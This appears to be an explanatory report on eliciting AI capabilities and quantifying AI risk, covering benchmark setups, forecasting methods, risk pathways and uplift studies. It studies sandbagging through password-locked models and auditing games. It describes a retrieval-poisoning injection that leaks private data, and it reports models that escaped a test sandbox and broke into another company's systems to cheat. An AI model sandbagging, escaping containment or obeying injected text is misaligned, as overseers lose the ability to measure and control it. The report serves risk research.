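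Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' results and have little confidence in any single one. Most are minimums, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Some are out of date, since reasoning models now work step by step without being asked. But the gap matters for risk because many people who could never afford to train a model like GPT-4 could afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so a technique that costs 0.05% of that would cost $25,000.

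Changing the prompt is the easiest way to elicit capabilities. It mostly shows whether the model had misunderstood the task or was not attempting it. Irrelevant details in the prompt can also affect performance. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Testing a model with tools and scaffolds shows what it can do when other software handles arithmetic, lookups and record-keeping. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Adding tools and scaffolds often takes mainly engineers' time, which Davidson and colleagues leave out of their estimates.

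Giving a model more computing time per answer shows whether it failed because the task was beyond it or because the test stopped too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI examined this by testing models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven difficult benchmarks. Published tests usually allow about 64,000 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and about 1 million per problem on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The researchers allowed 5 million and 10 million respectively. When a conversation grew too long for the model to process, software replaced the earlier part with a summary, a technique called compaction.

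On both benchmarks, and on tests of cyber skill and command-line work, scores kept rising as budgets grew well past the usual limits. Newer models also scored higher than older ones at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last, making progress look slower than it is.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against computing budget instead of a single score. The low end of the curve shows what someone could do with little computing power, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not reached the model's limit. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a time limit or poor handling of long conversations can also stop a model from improving.

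Repeated attempts bring out abilities that a model has but uses unreliably. In the AISI study, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task. They received feedback on whether each answer was right in one version of the test, and only confirmation that it had been saved in the other. Resubmitting raised scores on every benchmark where researchers studied it, and the feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a software engineering test. The version with feedback is closer to an attack in which it is immediately clear whether a step worked. The version without it better represents tasks such as making a toxin, where checking a result may be slow and dangerous.

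Testers can also use their budget for many short attempts instead of one long one. This worked best on stand-alone questions and worst on tasks where the model had to build on its own earlier work. Someone testing whether a model can break into a network would therefore learn more from a few long runs than from hundreds of short ones.

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can reveal abilities that no known prompt brings out. It requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and usually good examples of the task. The result can be ambiguous, because training may teach a new skill instead of revealing an old one. If a model improves greatly after a single example, that example can hardly have taught it the whole skill, but ten thousand examples might have. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions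 to distinguish teaching a skill from revealing one. The distinction matters less when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the setup. The benchmark is a set of games without instructions, scored on whether a system finishes and how efficiently it plays compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, although people could solve every game. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% in November.

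*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard setup and 100% with a "provider adapter", software that uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its models. Two other models have similar gaps.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
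| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's July investigation into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on the benchmark's games. OpenAI found that the official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

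OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. It did not retrain the model or tell it anything about the games. On the public set of games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Memory also mattered more than reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, so a tester who only raised the effort would have underestimated the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard setup.

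ARC Prize now reports both figures because they measure different things. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fairer. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

The higher figure is the right one for a risk assessor who wants to know what harm a model could enable. OpenAI uses the settings behind it in its own products and recommends them to other developers, so an attacker would not need to invent anything. The settings also meet Greenblatt and colleagues' standard for a reasonable prompt, because they preserve the model's own reasoning without supplying any facts about the games. If the benchmark measured a dangerous skill, an assessor who reported 70.3% would understate what a real user could achieve by changing the settings.

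The standard score is more useful for comparing companies, but the standard setup may hold back one company's models more than another's. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this setup with 81.2%, for example, but that lead does not show that it is the more capable model.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs a third score, the one it gets in the software they will use. A company whose software deletes the model's reasoning between steps should expect a score closer to the lower one, even if the model can do much better in other software.

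Part of the rise from under 1% to 100% came from better memory settings, as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. But scores on the standard setup also rose, from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so most of the progress came from better models.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Testers usually cannot tell how much they have missed, because nobody knows the true ability of an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with known hidden abilities. They trained each "password-locked" model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

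In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. Fine-tuning on high-quality answers recovered most of the hidden ability, and for tasks that required long answers, a single example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole program. Training on one group of locked problems often unlocked others too, even when they had different passwords.

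The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When the researchers used answers from a mediocre model, the locked model surpassed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples they added. This is a problem for companies that elicit a new model's abilities by training it on an older model's answers, as Anthropic did when testing Claude 3 for dangerous skills.

Nobody can write examples of abilities beyond any human expert, but testers can instead use reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to recognise good answers. In the study, this often worked, but only if the locked model occasionally produced a good answer before training. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that gave too few good answers to reward, and training recovered much less. Elicitation is therefore least dependable for the most advanced abilities, which may also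 be the most dangerous.

Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch it. One team trained five models, two of which were "locked", meaning they hid abilities. The other three were normal but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse investigators. A second team had 160 hours to find the locked models by reading transcripts, changing prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one locked model and mistaking all three normal ones for locked ones.

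The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct example from the test fully restored the performance of both locked models, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. This was because the same training sometimes improved normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model's abilities had been hidden.

An assessor who wants to estimate what a model can do may not need to know whether it was hiding capabilities. The score after fine-tuning is the better estimate whether the training removed a lock or helped an honest model understand the test. The type of training example matters more, because training on tasks where a model was not underperforming did not restore its performance on the tasks where it was. Fine-tuning on examples from a harmless subject may therefore reveal nothing about what the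 model can do in a dangerous one.

Newer studies have tried alternatives to fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Its method, which steers selected circuits inside the model, matched fine-tuning on these models but was fragile on coding tasks with a general reasoning model. The method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) begins with prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer. This step recovered part of the hidden ability without examples or training. The researchers also built a second lock, meant to be harder to open, that changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers.

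All these models are artificially weak, because someone locked them by a known method. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small networks trained with a lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. An ability that is hidden for other reasons could be harder still to recover. The experiments are useful for ruling out methods, since a method that cannot open a simple lock deserves little trust, but success on a simple lock is weaker evidence that a method will work in natural cases.

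### What no failures in 1,000 trials can show

Some behaviour is rare even when the setup is good. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions and it refuses every time. If the true chance of a harmful answer is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

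The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 harmful answers. The true number could also be zero, since the test cannot distinguish the two.

This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring it down to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials with no failures, and a person or program would have to check every answer. Even then, the bound would apply only to requests like those in the test, so it would not cover a new kind of jailbreak that an attacker found.

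Small chances also add up. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. When one such answer is enough to do harm, as with a working recipe for a weapon, a deployment can be dangerous even if each request carries very little risk.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

Counting failures discards information, because a refused request might have had a 1% chance of succeeding or a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each request and call it the elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request. The tester can also directly calculate the chance of one particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

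Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and more requests mean a worse worst case. Jones and colleagues found that the growth follows a regular pattern:

log(1/p) = c/nᵏ

Here p is the elicitation probability of the worst request expected among n requests, and the forecaster fits the constants c and k to the ten highest values in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods.

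For example, suppose a tester measures 1,000 requests. The worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the one at the edge of the top 1% has a 1 in a million chance. In base 10, log(1/p) falls from 6 to 4, or by a third, for a tenfold increase in n. The forecast assumes that it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of requests | log(1/p) | Chance for the worst request |
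|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 requests will probably include one that draws a harmful answer about once in every 60 tries, and anyone who found that request could repeat it until it worked.

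Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using automatically generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still about a factor of 50, because some forecasts of very small probabilities were far off.

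The method was better at predicting the share of requests that would exceed a given danger level. Its predictions were off by an average factor of six or seven, even though the test samples contained no such requests. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of at least 2,000. It also underestimated the worst request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a model that it should have fixed.

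Most of these experiments tracked one exact sentence per substance, although a model could give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

A tenfold error is tolerable when the alternative is a range from zero to 3,000, but it would be too large if a company needed to know whether to expect one harmful answer a year or ten. The longest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many requests as the sample, while popular models handle billions of requests a day. The method assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, so it cannot account for attackers who learn from their failures. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts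 during deployment, which would at least show when requests had begun to change.

### Forecasting the next model from smaller ones

The methods described so far apply to existing models. A company planning its next model would like to know what that model will be able to do, which is difficult to predict if abilities can appear abruptly, or only seem to.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, forecasts performance using about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Model families are hard to compare because some get much more out of the same amount of computation. The method assumes that a few underlying capabilities explain most benchmark scores, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into these capabilities. A forecaster can then use simple benchmarks to place all the models on a common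 scale, fit an S-shaped curve relating that scale to success on a harder task, and extend the curve to stronger models.

With this approach, several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed smooth curves that researchers could predict from smaller models' results. Scores on simple benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using tools over many steps. This is useful for risk assessment because simple benchmarks take fewer resources to run than agent tests. However, GPT-4 was already more than a year old, so the result shows that the method could have worked, but forecasting an unknown model is harder.

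An S-shaped curve is also hard to extend from its flat lower end. If every existing model scores close to zero, many curves fit the data equally well but give different predictions for when models will begin to succeed.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tune models on a task at which those models had done no better than guessing. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller size than ordinary models would, and more training data lowers that size further. The researchers vary the amount of data, fit a curve to the results, and use it to estimate the size at which ordinary models will begin to succeed.

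The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. In some cases, it accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would succeed. That range is short, since a new generation of models may use far more computation. The method also requires training examples of the ability, so it cannot forecast an ability nobody has thought of. For a dangerous ability, the company would have to collect harmful examples, train a model on them, and keep both secure.

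Even well-informed forecasts can be too low, as was Cotra's estimate of AI's time horizon for the end of 2026, and weak elicitation can add to the error. Small computing budgets hold back newer models more than older ones, so a forecaster who fits a trend to scores from a fixed budget will tend to underestimate progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets. Forecasters could then extend the whole curve and estimate what the next model will do with a few dollars of computing and with thousands.

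## How assessors trace a path from capability to harm

Assessors call the chain of steps from a capability to harm a risk pathway. For example, if the next model is forecast to manage week-long projects, harm would still require someone to misuse that ability, the attempt to work, and the victims to fail to stop it. The forecast alone therefore does not show how much harm to expect. Assessors can use the method of Wisakanto and colleagues to find these pathways and estimate how likely and how damaging each one is.

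Suppose companies use an AI agent to pay their suppliers. The agent can plan, and it has permission to send money from a company's bank account. An assessor wants to know whether this combination could lead to large-scale fraud within a year.

### Stretching one capability at a time

The assessor first records which version of the agent the assessment covers, what access the team has to it, and what period the estimates apply to. The method has eleven protocols of increasing depth. The one Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for a standard assessment includes combinations of capabilities as well as single ones.

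The assessor next does a bottleneck analysis, which considers improvements to one property of the system at a time. Suppose the agent can currently plan about a day's work. The assessor imagines it planning further ahead, with the same knowledge and payment limits. If it could plan a week's work, it could help a criminal send false invoices to a few companies and answer their questions. If it could plan a month's work, it could run thousands of these exchanges at once and change its approach whenever a bank closed an account. Somewhere between these two levels, small-scale fraud becomes large-scale, and the assessor records that point as a threshold to watch for in tests.

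The assessor then repeats the exercise with payment access, keeping planning at one day but removing the agent's $1,000 limit on each payment. The likely harm is now a single huge theft, which calls for a different safeguard. A cap on payment size would prevent that theft but would do little against thousands of small frauds.

For each property, the assessor looks for competence-based and incompetence-based hazards. The example so far has assumed that the agent is good at committing fraud. The agent could also be bad at spotting fraud and pay forged invoices that a human clerk would have questioned.

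### Checking combinations

Some harms require several properties at once, so the assessor next considers properties in pairs and checks whether each pair opens a new route to harm, makes an existing route worse, or changes the kind of harm. For example, planning and payment access together open a route to fraud. Adding detailed knowledge of accounting makes that route worse, because false invoices then look more ordinary.

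Wisakanto and colleagues list 43 capabilities, fields of knowledge and kinds of access, which can be combined into 903 pairs and 12,341 groups of three. They do not expect anyone to work through all the larger groups, and suggest starting from threats that people already know of or can imagine. This is practical, but assessors are most likely to miss the most surprising combinations.

### Working forward and backward

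A risk pathway in this method has six parts, which the fraud example would fill as follows.

| Part of the pathway | In the fraud example |
|---|---|
| Source | Planning ability and payment access |
| First hazard | The agent requests or sends money without proper authority |
| Intermediate steps | A criminal gains control of an agent; companies accept false invoices; the money moves on before anyone complains |
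| Propagation | Deliberate misuse, made worse because many companies rely on the same checking software and so make the same mistake |
| Final hazard | The checks that protect payments fail |
| Area of harm | The finances of the companies and their staff |

In forward chaining, the assessor starts with the source and works out what could happen next. The assessor can map the possibilities in an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step. For example, a company may pay the false invoice or query it. If it pays, the bank may stop the transfer or let it through. Each branch ends in a loss or a failed attempt.

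In backward chaining, the assessor starts with the harm and works out what must have come before it. If losses were large, money must have left many accounts without being recovered. The money could have left because staff paid false invoices, a criminal took over the agents, or someone corrupted the information the agents relied on. A fault tree records which of these causes must occur together and which are alternatives.

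Assessors who work forward from planning ability can easily miss the last cause, since it requires very little planning. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an attacker adds a document with hidden instructions to a system's files. The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine query and sends private data to an outsider. In the fraud example, the document could simply contain new bank details for a supplier.

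Assessors can start backward chaining from real incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) traced 499 publicly reported incidents from the harm back to the failures behind it. Most involved failures in how people used the system, and malicious use was common. The people harmed were mostly not the users, whereas an earlier study of AI incidents in general found the opposite. An assessor of the payment agent should therefore consider companies that have never bought it, since they may receive the false invoices.

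These incidents show which routes to harm are real, but not how likely they are. The databases don't record how often people used the systems without harm, and reporters notice some kinds of harm more than others. The researchers also assumed the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred.

### Turning a pathway into a number

Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for the probability of a harmful scenario:

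P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the agent can plan well enough for a large fraud. A model that failed the tests would not bring this figure down to zero, because test scores are only lower bounds. The assessor puts the chance that criminals seriously attempt the fraud within the year at 1%, and the chance that an attempt causes losses of around $500 million at 5%. These values are only illustrative:

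0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00045

This is about 1 in 2,200. The assessor reports the result as one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, rather than as that figure. Here the band is level 5, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Severity has six levels, each defined by several kinds of damage. Three of the columns in the framework's appendix look like this:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
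|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

A $500 million scam is one of the listed examples of level 2. A final table combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is the part that matters for the fraud:

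| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Level 6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Level 5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Level 4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The fraud scenario has a risk level of 3, but expected losses vary widely within its cell. They range from $20,000 (a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $200 million) to $7 million (a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $7 billion), which is 350 times as much.

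The tables also contain some mistakes. The first three severity levels and the fifth equate each death with $10 million of damage, so level 4 should probably start at $400 billion instead of $40 billion. Two poker hands are swapped in the likelihood examples, which are meant to help assessors judge small probabilities. Four of a kind, at about 1 in 4,200, belongs in level 5, and a straight flush, at about 1 in 70,000, belongs in level 4. Throwing a double six three times in a row has a probability of about 1 in 47,000 but is listed as happening at least once in 1,000 tries. An assessor who relied on these examples could misjudge a likelihood by one or two levels.

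### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 5% has to be the chance of serious losses in the circumstances in which criminals would try, which may be quite different from the chance in an average year.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that banks' fraud checks will be strong this year and a 20% chance that they will be weak. If they are strong, the chance of an attempt is 0.5% and the chance that it causes serious losses is 1%. If they are weak, the figures are 3% and 21%, because criminals notice the weakness and it also helps them succeed. Averaged over both cases, the chances are exactly 1% and 5%, as before. But the chance of both an attempt and serious losses is:

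0.8 × 0.005 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.21 = 0.0013

Multiplying this by 0.9 for the capability gives about 1 in 850, which is 2.6 times the first answer. The scenario moves up a band, from risk level 3 to 4. The formula is correct, but the assessor should have used 13% (0.0013 divided by 0.01) for the last term instead of 5%. For groups of pathways that share causes, like this one, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of each event changes with the others.

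The number of people who might try also matters. If the 1% applied to each of 200 criminal groups, acting independently, the chance of at least one major fraud would be about 1 in 12, and the risk level would be 5. The assessor applies the 90% only once because all the groups would use the same agent, which either has the capability or doesn't.

### Why the framework keeps the highest risk

An assessor may find several scenarios for one group of capabilities. If the fraud scenario scored 3 and another, such as an attack on the payment system itself, scored 7, the framework would report the higher score, 7, for the group. An average would be 5, and adding eight trivial scenarios at level 0 would lower it to 1 without making the system any safer. Under averaging, a developer could therefore get a reassuring score by adding trivial scenarios.

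When team members still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the framework likewise keeps the highest well-justified estimate. This protects against underestimates but makes overestimates more likely. If each of four assessors independently had a one in five chance of placing a scenario a band too high, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did. The discussion should catch some of these mistakes, but may miss those that all the assessors share.

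The highest level also doesn't show how many scenarios reached it, so ten separate routes to a level 5 harm get the same headline score as one. The framework therefore produces a table that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, which readers should look at alongside the score.

### What uplift studies measure

The assessor still needs evidence for the terms that describe misuse. Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system, help with the last of these terms. The most detailed evidence comes from biology.

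Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models beforehand, and the researchers who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

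The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The largest difference in AI's favour was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Even this difference could have been chance (P = 0.059). When the researchers later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

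So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and the models' strong scores on biology benchmarks. One is that benchmarks overestimate how much models help beginners, who can't tell a good answer from a bad one and may need to see a technique to learn it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and models often gave wrong DNA sequences. The other is that the trial underestimates what practised users could achieve, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which is some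 evidence against this explanation. Both could be partly true, and the researchers say their trial cannot distinguish between them.

They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was easier than real life because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But the models are now well over a year old, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks.

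On computer-based tasks, beginners benefit much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test in which both groups received the key scientific paper. On that test, people with AI scored 0.53, compared with 0.58 for those without. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit on such tasks comes from help finding the right literature, which neither group needed once they had the paper.

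Fraud happens mostly on computers, so uplift there may be closer to the second study than to the first. Neither provides a figure for it. But the calculation is easy to show if the assessor borrows 1.42 for illustration. If an attempt succeeds 5% of the time with the agent, it would succeed about 3.5% of the time without it. Only the difference, 1.5 percentage points, is the agent's doing:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.015 = 0.000135

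The extra risk is about 1 in 7,400, less than a third of the total. This assumes that the agent does not also lead more people to try, which an uplift study cannot measure because every participant is assigned the task.

### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and a new model is usually released before they finish. Benchmark scores are available almost immediately, but a given score doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to link scores to risk by asking cybersecurity experts in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

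Their scenario was close to the payment fraud. A criminal group tricks an employee of a large company with a targeted email, installs malware, and then steals data or money. The researchers asked only whether the group would succeed in creating and installing the malware, and told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%. They presented five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it for five minutes and revised it.

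The experts thought that the models of early 2025 would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. They disagreed widely, and the group was small. Eleven of the 20 people invited agreed to take part, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the task.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, built a fuller method on this idea. For each scenario, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many groups would attempt the attack, how often each would try, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a success would do. It makes these estimates first for attackers without AI and then for attackers with it.

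Suppose 20 groups each attempt the fraud ten times a year. An attempt has a 30% chance of getting past the first email, a 25% chance at the malware step and a 10% chance of getting the money out, and each success costs $2 million. The expected yearly loss is:

20 × 10 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.1 × $2 million = $3 million

If AI raises the probability of the malware step to 35%, the loss becomes $4.2 million, and at 65% it becomes $7.8 million. If AI also doubles the number of groups able to try, both losses double. An assessor who studied only the malware step would miss this doubling.

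In practice, the experts give a range for each quantity, and a Monte Carlo simulation draws values from these ranges thousands of times, recalculating the loss each time. The result is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance of losing more than $15 million", which a regulator can compare with a limit. But if the simulation draws each value separately when the quantities really rise and fall together, it will produce too few extreme years.

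The biology trial offers a rare chance to compare expert forecasts with results. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the central tasks. Only 6.6% of those without AI and 5.2% of those with it did, so the forecasts overestimated both the beginners' ability and how much AI would help them. One trial with so few successes cannot show that experts always exaggerate AI's effect, but it is a reason to treat an estimate like "40% to 65%" as an opinion that further evidence could easily change.

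### Why the same capability adds different risk for different people

An agent that plans well is much more useful to some criminals than to others. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, explains this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, skill, equipment and contacts. AI can add some rungs, such as instructions for enriching uranium, but not others, such as the centrifuges.

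Suppose the fraud requires two things, a good plan and a way to move stolen money, and that AI raises anyone's chance of having a good plan to at least 90%. The figures are again invented:

| Actor | Good plan, without AI | Can move the money | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Expert criminal group | 40% | 80% | 32% | 72% |
| State | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

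The novice becomes nine times as likely to succeed but still almost always fails, because AI doesn't provide the missing step. The state gains nothing on this measure, though AI might let it work faster or with fewer people. The criminal group gains most, since it mainly lacked planning.

The total risk also depends on how many criminal groups and novices try. If 50 groups tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 16 to 36. If 10,000 novices tried, it would rise from 10 to 90. A small increase in each novice's chance of success can therefore add more risk than a large increase in each group's chance, at least if their successes do similar damage.

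The steps AI cannot supply on the path from capability to harm differ between fields. Computer attacks take place entirely online, so AI can supply most of the steps. In biology, CSIS cites a study in which researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and found 16 that worked, but they were experts with specially trained models and a laboratory. For nuclear weapons, CSIS reports an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI would mainly help states that already have scientists and nuclear facilities. The same planning score in all three fields would therefore not imply the same risk.

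Sometimes the actor is the AI system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find information that would help them cheat on the test. Nobody had misused the models in the ordinary sense. For cases like this, the middle term of the formula has to be the chance that the system uses its capability in a way nobody intended. An uplift study with human volunteers cannot measure this propensity.

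### Objections to the method

Many people distrust numbers like 0.00045 for events that have never happened. Wisakanto and colleagues agree that exact figures would be spurious, so they use broad bands. They argue that a band with written reasons is easier to challenge than a statement that a harm is "plausible".

The bands only partly solve the problem, because multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If the estimated chances of misuse and of harm could each be five times too high or too low, the fraud's probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 56,000 to 1 in 90. Its risk level could then be anything from 2 to 5, so a report that gave only the final "3" would be misleading. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the assessor should look for better evidence about criminals before running another planning test.

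A harder problem is that almost nobody can check the results. Rare events provide too few cases to compare with the predictions, and Wisakanto and colleagues had not published a full worked assessment of a leading model when they released the framework. *PRA for AI's A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a page on the project's website, describes its workbook as an alpha version. *PRA for AI's Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* also warns that assessors may give inconsistent estimates, that the examples in the tables may narrow their thinking, that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise, and that new models may quickly make it out of date.

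Wisakanto and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence is also risky when the harm could be enormous, and that assessors can test their judgement on past cases or early indicators. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions at least make it possible to see when a model is wrong. If their six-step method predicted a tenfold rise in losses from cyberattacks and annual losses stayed the same, the model would clearly need revision. This check works for fraud and cybercrime because they cause losses every year. For a harm expected once in 1,000 years, a decade without it would provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right.

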